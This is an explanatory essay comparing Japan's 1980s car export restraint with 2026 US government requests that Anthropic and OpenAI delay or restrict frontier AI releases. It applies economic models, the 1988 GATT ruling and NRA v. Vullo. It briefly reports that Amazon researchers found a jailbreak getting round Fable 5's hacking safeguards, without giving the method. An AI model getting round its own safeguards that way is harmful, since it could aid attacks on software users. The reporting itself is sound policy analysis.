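# Government-requested AI release delays and competition: what voluntary export restraints show

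## Voluntary export restraints and the 2026 requests to delay AI models

A voluntary export restraint (VER) is a limit on exports that the exporting country or its firms accept under the threat of a harsher measure by the importing country. The best-known example is Japan's limit on car exports to the United States from 1981 to 1994. In June 2026 the US government made a similar request to a domestic company when it asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to delay the general release of a new AI model. Two weeks earlier, the government had used export controls to force OpenAI's rival Anthropic to take two models off the market. OpenAI agreed to the delay without a legal order. A requested release delay is a postponement or narrowing of a release that a developer accepts at a government's request, without a legal order.

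Economists have spent about forty years measuring how the car restraint affected prices, profits and products. The AI requests are only months old, so the trade evidence is a useful starting point for judging their effects, though how much of it applies depends on the facts of the two cases.

### How a VER differs from a tariff and an import quota

A government can reduce imports with a tariff, an import quota, or a voluntary export restraint (VER). A tariff raises the price of each imported unit, so buyers purchase fewer. Under an import quota, the importing government caps the number of units and issues licences to import them. Under a VER, the importing government persuades the exporting country to cap its exports, and the exporting country counts the units and decides how much each of its firms may ship.

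An invented example shows why the choice between a tariff, a quota and a VER matters. Suppose Americans buy 2 million foreign cars a year at $6,000 each, and would pay $7,000 each if only 1.7 million came in. A tariff of $1,000, an import quota of 1.7 million and a VER of 1.7 million would each raise the buyer's price by $1,000, or $1.7 billion a year in total. Under the tariff, the US Treasury collects that money. Under the quota, it goes to the holders of import licences, who can buy cars abroad at $6,000 and sell them at home for $7,000. Under the VER, foreign carmakers charge $7,000 and keep the difference. Economists call this extra profit per unit a scarcity rent, since it exists only because the restraint keeps supply short. Toshihiro Atsumi's *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (2017) gives this rent as the reason for ranking a VER below a tariff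 or a quota for the importing country.

The rent also helps explain why an exporter would agree to a restraint. The other reason is the implicit threat, the harsher measure the exporter expects if it refuses, whether or not anyone states it. An exporter that expects a strict quota or a high tariff may well prefer a limit it can administer itself.

VERs appeal to importing countries partly for political reasons. In March 1974 the American union United Auto Workers (UAW) sent its director for international affairs to Tokyo to ask for a VER on cars. According to Atsumi, the union preferred a Japanese restraint to American import restrictions because the union had a record of supporting free trade. It also hoped the restraint would give US manufacturers time to develop small, economical models. The Japanese side rejected the argument, blaming petrol prices for the US car industry's slump. But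 when Britain's trade secretary came with a similar request in September 1975, Japanese manufacturers held their exports to Britain at the previous year's level.

### The Japanese car restraint, 1981 to 1994

By 1980 the American industry was in much worse trouble. Japan shipped 1.82 million cars to the United States that year, up from 0.68 million in 1974. Imports from all countries took 26.2% of American car sales, up from 13.8% six years earlier. The Big Three (General Motors, Ford and Chrysler) together lost more than $4 billion.

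In June 1980 the UAW petitioned the US International Trade Commission under section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary protection for an industry that imports have seriously injured. Ford also filed a petition. The Japanese manufacturers' association replied that Americans were buying imported cars for their fuel economy and that the industry's unemployment had other causes. The commission rejected both petitions in November.

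With that route closed, supporters of import limits turned to Congress and the incoming Reagan administration. Early in 1981 Senators John Danforth and Lloyd Bentsen introduced a bill to cap imports of Japanese cars at 1.6 million a year for three years. The administration preferred that Japan limit its own exports, and William Brock, the US Trade Representative, opened talks with Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Japan announced the restraint on 1 May 1981.

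The first-year limit was 1.68 million cars, a little above the figure in the Senate bill and about 8% below Japan's actual exports in 1980. Under the announcement, the second-year limit would be 1.68 million plus 16.5% of any growth in the American market. The two governments would later discuss a third year, but the arrangement was to end by March 1984 in any case. Manufacturers had to report their exports to the Japanese government every month.

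American car sales fell from 8.5 million in 1981 to 8.0 million in 1982, so there was no growth to share, and the limit stayed where it was. In December 1982 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require American content in cars. The Senate shelved it, but its supporters brought it back two months later. In 1983 the Big Three earned $6.3 billion, and some Japanese firms hoped that the recovery would end the restraint. But in November Brock and a new MITI minister agreed to extend it for a fourth year, past the end date Japan had first announced, with a higher limit.

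| Japanese fiscal year (April to March) | Limit (million cars) | Exports in the calendar year (million cars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.68 | 1.76 |
| 1982 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| 1983 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 1984 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| 1985 to 1991 | 2.30 | 2.22 in 1985, 2.35 in 1986, 1.76 in 1991 |
| 1992 and 1993 | 1.65 | 1.58, then 1.45 |

Exports seem to exceed the limit in some years because the export figures follow the calendar year and the limits follow the fiscal year. Atsumi reports that the manufacturers stayed within the limit every year.

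On 1 March 1985 President Reagan announced that the United States was no longer asking for the restraint. MITI, wary of new disputes, kept the restraint but raised the limit to 2.3 million cars later that month, and went on renewing it. The restraint lasted thirteen years, nine of them after the United States stopped asking for it.

From the late 1980s, exports fell short of the limit. Honda had started building cars in the United States in 1982, and almost all the other Japanese carmakers followed within the decade. In 1993 they built 1.54 million vehicles there, more than they shipped from Japan. The Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, banned VERs and similar "gray-zone" arrangements, and Japan let the car restraint end in March 1994. By most estimates, the restraint had by then cost the United States billions of dollars.

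### The AI record of 2026

The events of 2026 mostly concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are frontier developers, meaning that their models are at or near the highest level of capability available. The events began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. In the table below, a limited preview is a first release to a small set of approved customers before general release. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models. A dash means the column does not apply or the detail is not public.

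| Date in 2026 | Model | What the government asked or ordered | Legal form | Length | Who kept access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos | Nothing; Anthropic chose a restricted release | Company decision, in coordination with security agencies | No end date | 12 launch partners, then about 40 more US companies |
| May | Models of participating developers | Access for testing by CAISI | Voluntary agreements | – | – |
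| Around May | Mythos | An end to one foreign telecoms company's access | Informal request; Anthropic complied | – | The other approved organisations |
| 2 June | Future "covered frontier models" | Early access for the government | Executive Order 14409, voluntary, with licensing disclaimed | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The government |
| 12 June, daytime | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A fix or a withdrawal | Demand without a legal order; Anthropic did not comply | Hours | All existing customers |
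| 12 June, evening | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government approval before any foreign national could use them | Export control directive from the Commerce Department | 18 days, to 30 June | No customers at first; from 26 June, more than 100 US companies and agencies for Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A limited preview before general release | Request; OpenAI complied | 13 days, to 9 July | About 20 organisations |
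| August | Covered frontier models | Terms unpublished | Voluntary framework | – | – |
| 29 September | Models of six companies | Four safety commitments | Nonbinding accord | – | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic's latest frontier model | No public request; Anthropic chose to delay | Company decision | Six weeks, possibly longer | – |
| 3 December | Models of the same six companies | Dates for the accord's commitments | Nonbinding | Deadlines of 31 December and 31 January | – |

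Anthropic restricted Mythos on its own initiative. As Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*, the company first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, under a programme called Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. About 40 more US software companies then received access, in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it.

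The trouble started when Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. The episode damaged the government's trust in Anthropic. Before Anthropic's next release, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls.

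Government testing of new models was already established practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI's May 2026 agreements continue this practice. Agreeing to let officials test a model is a much smaller concession than agreeing to postpone its release, although a test that takes several weeks can delay the release just as long.

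#### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and a framework for voluntary review. The director of the NSA would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models", meaning those subject to the review. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early use.

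The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to *other trusted partners*. Press accounts often shorten this to "30 days before release", but the order sets no period between the partners' access and general release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that a rejected May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and that some people in the industry had pressed for 14.

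Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service warned, however, that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

#### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new version of Mythos for Glasswing partners, but has safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

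Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and the treasury secretary on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, later wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

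That same afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed government approval before giving any user abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that it would therefore switch both models off for everyone, and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

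An export control of this sort is a legal order by which a government restricts what its own firms may supply to foreigners, whereas a VER limits what foreign firms sell in the requesting government's market. The directive matters here because it showed every other American developer what could follow a refusal.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. The Commerce Department soon eased the controls. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number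 at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable future models so they could test them before broad release. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* adds that the company agreed to look for security risks and fix them without waiting to be told, help write standards for later models, and inform the government of any malicious use. Anthropic made these promises about later launches while an order was keeping its best products off the market.

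#### The request to OpenAI

While the Anthropic controls were still in place, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners at first. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This is consistent with an administration official's statement to Axios on 13 June that anything at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

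OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it had changed the plan at the government's request. It objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. OpenAI said it complied because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

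About 20 organisations received access, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, described the administration as approving access customer by customer. The difference matters for competition because a government that approves each customer also decides which firms can use the newest model before their rivals.

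CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope rested entirely with the companies.

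#### Framework, accord and deadlines

In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) set out its gaps in *The Many Open Questions*. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argued that the framework was voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and its case rests on the sequence of events in June because the framework's terms are not public.

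On 29 September the White House presented another executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, which contained four commitments and no dates.

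The deadlines followed on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the five commitments concerns when a model is released, so they are not requested release delays. They are included here because they involve the same government and several of the same firms.

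As far as is publicly known, no government requested the year's longest postponement either. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November Anthropic put off the model's release to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei warned that the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Developers can have their own reasons to wait, so estimating the cost of a government request requires asking how long the developer would have waited without it.

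It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI (owned by SpaceX) has received a request like the one to OpenAI. Because the framework is secret, a developer that had not yet announced a launch date could agree to a delay without outsiders knowing.

### How the two cases differ

The car restraint limited how many cars Japanese manufacturers could ship for thirteen years, however many Americans wanted. The request to OpenAI instead delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days, after which the company could sell it to as many customers as its computers could serve. The AI restriction was far tighter while it lasted. Only about 20 organisations could use the model during the limited preview, whereas the VER in its first year still let in about 92% as many Japanese cars as had come in 1980.

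The purposes also differ. In 1981 Washington was helping American carmakers and their workers against foreign competitors. The VER was meant to reduce Japanese sales, and higher profits for Detroit were close to its stated aim. In 2026 Washington restrained American companies and gave security as its reason. Any customers OpenAI lost to a rival developer during those 13 days were a side effect, and the rival could as easily have been Chinese as American. A release delay therefore succeeds if testers find a weakness in the safeguards, or if defenders repair their software before attackers get the model. Higher profits for OpenAI's competitors would not count as success.

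Japan's limit also applied to all its carmakers together, and one ministry monitored the total. The U.S. government instead asked one developer at a time to delay particular models. While OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, other developers could keep selling their existing models. The August framework may have changed this by setting common terms for every covered model, but its secrecy makes that hard to judge.

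American car dealers could find out how many Japanese cars would arrive that year because the export limit was published, but OpenAI could tell its customers only that it hoped for general release "in the coming weeks".

Finally, the government could impose the harsher measure much more easily in 2026. Carrying out the threat behind the VER would have required Congress to pass a quota bill and either get the president's signature or override his veto. In 2026, the Commerce Department only had to send a letter, and Anthropic's models were offline within five hours of its arrival.

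## How to tell whether a restraint is voluntary

No law obliged Japan to limit its car exports in 1981, or OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in 2026. How free either was to refuse depends on what it expected to happen if it did, so the first step in judging a request is to find out what the firm expected. If a developer would have delayed its model without any threat, the delay and any losses from it are the result of a business decision. If it agreed only to avoid an export ban, the request worked like a regulation, and the losses should be attributed to government policy.

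### The acceptance condition

A firm that receives a request can compare the cost of complying with the expected cost of refusing. Let C be the cost of the delay, S the cost of the harsher measure the firm fears, and p the probability that the government imposes that measure after a refusal. The firm complies when

C ≤ p × S

Suppose a delay would cost a developer $60 million and an order to take its model off the market would cost it $400 million (both figures are invented). If the developer puts the chance of an order at 10% if it refuses, the expected cost of refusing is $40 million, so it refuses. At 25%, the expected cost is $100 million, so it complies. The break-even probability is 60/400, or 15%.

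A firm may therefore comply even if it thinks an order is quite unlikely. Officials need not mention an order, or even intend one, because p is the firm's own estimate. A company that could not survive a $400 million loss would comply at an even lower probability.

The threat has to depend on the firm's answer. Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, modelled a firm's value as the average of its profits with and without regulation, weighted by the probability of regulation. If that probability stays the same whatever the firm does, the threat makes the firm less valuable but gives it no reason to change its conduct. So p should be the amount by which refusing raises the probability of an order. If the developer expects a 30% chance of an order after refusing and a 20% chance after complying, complying lowers the chance by only ten percentage points. That reduction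 is worth $40 million, which is less than the $60 million the delay costs.

The same condition also gives the lowest probability of an order that would explain a developer's agreement. A developer that accepts a $60 million delay only because it fears an order that would cost it $400 million must think the order is at least 15% likely. If the delay cost only $4 million, a probability of 1% would be enough, so agreeing to a cheap delay is weak evidence of pressure.

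A firm may also have motives other than fear. Japan kept its car restraint for nine years after the United States stopped asking for it. An AI developer may agree to a delay because it wants more time for testing, or good relations with officials who buy its products. Any such benefit reduces C, and if C falls to zero, the firm would delay without a threat.

### Threats against one firm and against an industry

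In this example, a developer that refuses bears the whole sanction alone. An industry-wide law would hurt every firm, including those that had cooperated, so each firm can hope the others will do enough to prevent it.

Environmental economists have studied this problem because governments often ask polluters to cut emissions voluntarily, with legislation as the alternative. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents a model in which a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that benefits both. The firm generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

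*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical factories, each emitting 10 units of pollution. The government wants to cut total emissions to 16 units and threatens both factories with a tax of $4 a unit if they miss the target. The factories split the 4-unit cut equally if both take part, and a factory that takes part alone must make the whole cut. Each cell below shows factory A's profit, then factory B's.

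| | B takes part | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **A does not** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both factories take part, either can gain $4 by dropping out. But once one has dropped out, the other makes the whole cut alone, because it earns $84 that way and would earn only $64 under the tax. The industry meets the target, but at a higher total cost than if the factories had shared the cut. With a tougher target of 12 units, a factory that complies alone earns $36, the same as it would under the tax, so it is also a stable outcome for both to refuse.

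Industry-wide threats can still work, but less reliably. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that firms can head off regulation by giving consumers part of what they want, because organising politically takes money and effort. In its data on toxic chemicals, firms reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups, the paper's measure of the threat, went up. Dawson and Segerson note that free-riding in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model takes the form of every firm doing too little.

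The same problem appears in the invented AI figures. Suppose six developers each face a $400 million loss from a new law, and each can reduce the chance of that law by five percentage points by accepting a $60 million delay. One developer's delay saves it an expected $20 million and saves the six together $120 million. Each refuses, although all six would be better off if all agreed. If the government instead tells one developer that its own model has a 25% chance of being taken off the market if it refuses, that developer complies. There are few frontier developers, however, so a single refusal might do more to provoke a law than these numbers assume.

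### Evidence that threats change conduct

Researchers cannot observe how likely a manager thinks a threat is to be carried out, but they can compare firms that have more to fear with firms that have less, or periods of threat with quieter periods.

Erfle and McMillan studied the 1979 oil crisis by comparing the prices of major domestic oil companies with those of less visible sellers, using television coverage of the crisis to measure political pressure. When coverage was heavy, the major companies held down their home heating oil prices relative to those of the other sellers. Coverage had no such effect on the price of residual fuel oil, which electric utilities bought. Since the same companies sold both fuels, general differences between large and small firms cannot easily explain the result.

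A companion study, *Testing the Regulatory Threat Hypothesis* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1989), found that coverage affected domestic companies' heating oil prices but not foreign companies'. *Regulation via Threats* (Erfle, McMillan and Grofman, 1990) found that large, visible firms showed less restraint when the government was busy with other issues or when unrest in the Middle East gave them an outside reason to raise prices. In both situations a price rise was less likely to bring regulation, so the acceptance condition would predict this result.

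The drug industry faced a similar threat in 1993, when President Clinton's health care task force was considering price controls. Drug prices had been rising three times as fast as inflation, but by 1993 their growth had slowed to about the inflation rate, according to the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) studied the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs. In the six months to October 1993, 82 of the 162 price changes in the data were between 4.15% and 4.25%. In earlier periods, no more than one or two had been at 4.2%.

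The drug makers' pledges illustrate free-riding. Merck promised in 1990 to limit its price rises to inflation, and no other major company followed. By March 1993, with price controls under discussion, nine companies had made the pledge, and twelve more joined during the year. The trade association also asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a joint limit, but the department refused.

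The evidence is weak in places. Ellison and Wolfram expected the most vulnerable firms to hold back most. Companies that sold more to the elderly, and so were more exposed to Medicare rules, were more likely to settle on 4.2%, but the link is significant only at the 10% level in their fullest estimate. Companies with longer patents were no more likely to do so. The pattern was also much weaker in the prices antibiotic buyers paid than in list prices, possibly because firms restrained themselves mainly where politicians could see it.

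Share prices give a direct measure of what one threat cost credit card issuers, because it came almost without warning. On 11 November 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he would like to see card rates come down. One business day later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* (Stango, 2002) found that the largest issuers' shares lost more than 10% over ten days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. That loss is roughly investors' estimate of p × S.

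The cap never became law, but issuers cut their rates, and the larger, more visible ones cut more. When an issuer announced a cut while the cap was threatened, its shares and its rivals' shares rose strongly. At other times, a similar cut had raised the issuer's shares a little and lowered its rivals' slightly. Investors evidently believed that one company's concession protected the rest, which makes free-riding attractive. Stango is cautious about how much of the fall in rates the threat caused, because rates were also falling for other reasons in the 1990s.

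In all three industries, firms held prices down to prevent a regulation that might never have come. The request to OpenAI was about a release date, and it came while an order against a competitor was still in force. That should have made the threat more credible than any the card issuers faced, although its effect on Anthropic can't be measured from a share price, because Anthropic did not file for its stock market listing until October.

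### The 1988 GATT ruling

Trade lawyers have had to decide when a request amounts to a restriction. As the Jean Monnet Program (2006) observes in its teaching materials, many VERs were voluntary only formally. In the leading case, Japan had agreed with the United States in 1986 to monitor its semiconductor makers' exports to other countries and prevent sales below cost. The European Economic Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization. Japan replied that its measures could not be restrictions because they were not legally binding.

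The GATT panel disagreed. It accepted that governments consult and advise industry all the time and that not every request counts. But a request is equivalent to a mandatory rule if it meets two criteria:

- **Incentives:** there are reasonable grounds to believe that firms had sufficient incentives or disincentives to comply.
- **Dependence:** the restriction essentially depends on government action or intervention.

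On incentives, the panel noted that every chipmaker knew of Japan's promise to Washington and knew that the government could identify anyone who sold below cost. Some firms still carried on as before at first, and the government took further measures that secured compliance. MITI, the ministry that also ran the car restraint, made repeated direct requests, collected cost data from producers, and issued supply and demand forecasts that led them to cut output. Exporters faced heavy penalties if they failed to report their prices.

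To judge whether the restraint depended on the government, the panel looked at how the firms behaved when government pressure was lighter. Between September 1986 and January 1987 they had been willing to produce and sell more, so it was reasonable to attribute their later restraint to the government. The panel also counted peer pressure and a "climate of uncertainty" about permitted exports as part of how the system worked. The system differed from a formal export control only in lacking a legal obligation, which the panel called a difference in form rather than substance.

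The panel also ruled that delay alone can be a restriction. Under an earlier decision, a licence counted as automatic if it was issued within five working days of the application. The panel found that Japan broke the rules by taking up to three months to issue some export licences.

The following March, Japan changed its system to collect export prices only after the chips had shipped (Raghavan, 1989, *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*). In a later WTO dispute, the United States and the panel agreed that the incentives test was not the only possible test.

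### The coercion test in *NRA v. Vullo*

American courts ask a related question when officials press private companies to act against someone's speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent insurers letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. A lower court had found the letters even-handed and unthreatening.

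The Court unanimously let the NRA's case proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", made in order to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts have used four factors to decide this, and the Court endorsed them as guides:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
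- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

None of the four is decisive. The threat can be implicit, and an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. A recipient will feel less free to ignore a request from an official with more direct authority, but even an official without formal power can coerce. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a 1963 case in which a state commission could only recommend prosecutions, yet its notices had led a distributor to withdraw books. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts can also treat a threat of future regulation as coercive. Lawyers often call such informal pressure "jawboning".

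Both tests have limits here. The GATT rule concerns trade between countries, and *Vullo* covers only pressure meant to punish or suppress speech. A developer relying on *Vullo* would have to show that releasing a model is speech and that officials meant to punish or suppress it, even though their stated reason was security. The Court also took the NRA's allegations as true because there had been no trial. Outside court, the tests are still useful as a list of facts to look for.

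### The Fable directive

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June was a legal order, so neither test is needed. The tests are more useful for judging the demand made earlier that day, that Anthropic fix or withdraw its models.

The demand fails the GATT incentives test because Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic's position was like that of the Japanese chipmakers that kept selling in late 1986 until their government did more. The acceptance condition implies that Anthropic thought either that an order was unlikely or that withdrawing its new product would cost too much.

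Under the *Vullo* factors, the same demand looks coercive. The government had authority over exports and, according to an Anthropic source, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The results differ because the panel considered whether a request takes effect, while the Court considered how a reasonable recipient would understand it, and a firm can recognise a threat and still refuse.

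The order applied only to foreign users, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block the model for everyone and knew the order would do so. It also questions whether safety was the real motive, given the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to permit every lawful use, and the Pentagon had named it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The litigation concerns military use, so it cannot settle why the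 Commerce Department acted in June. But Anthropic's competitors could see that the government had been willing to act against one company in several ways.

### The GPT-5.6 request

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its limited preview as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Sam Altman called the process "very productive" the day after the company announced that it would release the model widely.

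The request nevertheless easily meets the incentives criterion. Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier after it refused a similar request, and Fable 5 was still unavailable. The request very probably meets the dependence criterion too, since OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch when the government asked. Roytburg and Nolan also report that OpenAI gave officials the names of proposed customers and that the officials gave feedback. However, OpenAI also said people would spend two more weeks testing the model's defences before launch, so it may have had some use for the time.

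The *Vullo* factors are less conclusive. No public account of the request describes a threat or an unfriendly tone. The two White House offices that made the request cannot impose export controls, but the Commerce Department, which is part of the same administration, had just imposed some. OpenAI has not said that it felt threatened. It said that cooperation was the surest way to a broad release. This reason is ambiguous, because a company would have to cooperate to get a quick release only if the government could prevent one.

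Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and OpenAI's preview lasted 13. If OpenAI expected an order to keep its model offline for as long as Fable 5, and each lost day did equal damage, complying was worthwhile only if it put the chance of an order above 13/18, or 72%. But nobody knew on 26 June how long the controls on Fable would last. If OpenAI feared a 90-day ban, the threshold would have been about 14%. It would be lower still if taking a model away from existing customers does more damage than making new ones wait. OpenAI is unlikely to have put the chance of an order below 14% that week, so the implicit threat alone could explain its decision.

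### The September accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September is the hardest of the three to classify. The White House presented it, and everyone involved knew what had happened in June. But the original text set no dates and did not postpone any model. The companies gave up little by signing, so even a small threat or a wish for good publicity would be enough to explain why they did.

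Dependence is just as hard to establish. To make the comparison the GATT panel made for the chipmakers, outsiders would need to know which safety teams, audits and controls each company would have adopted anyway. Anthropic delayed its model in November without any public request, so at least one signatory had safety plans of its own. The deadlines added in December make the accord more demanding. If a company misses one and the government responds, or visibly does nothing, outsiders will learn much more about the threat behind the accord than they could from the signing.

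On the *Vullo* factors, the government's authority is clear, but there is no public sign of a threat to a company that declined to sign. The government could still have coerced companies in private. The public facts support calling the accord voluntary much more strongly than they support calling the GPT-5.6 delay voluntary.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

The White House denies that it runs an approval system. After OpenAI announced its general release, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. According to the same article, both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models received nods from the government before their wide release. The denial may be legally accurate, since the June order disclaims licensing. But by the GATT panel's reasoning, a firm may not have been free to refuse even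 if it had no legal obligation to comply.

Critics say that the government has created a licensing system without calling it one. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it as a "backdoor licensing regime" that repurposes existing legal powers, and the former Trump adviser Dean Ball called it informal licensing without consistent rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. This is the strongest part of the criticism, because a company that doesn't know the standard can't simply meet it and release its model. Its safest course is to wait until officials seem satisfied, so the uncertainty adds to the pressure, as the GATT panel recognised. One source told Axios that the Anthropic controls might have been avoidable if government and industry had already agreed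 how to rate the severity of a jailbreak.

Large developers may instead cooperate because they expect to benefit. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written after the June order but before the directive against Anthropic, argued that leading companies could use a voluntary review to secure their position as "trusted partners" and keep competitors out. It also argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute. The Commerce Department avoided that problem by using existing export law. A company can both fear an order and expect an advantage from the process, in which case it will comply under a weaker threat than if fear were its only motive.

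Anthropic described the threat to investors in its share prospectus, made public on 26 October. It warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" and of enforcement that similar competitors might not face (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The risks it listed include the possible return of export controls, the White House's pre-release framework, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The company still expects to continue its political advocacy.

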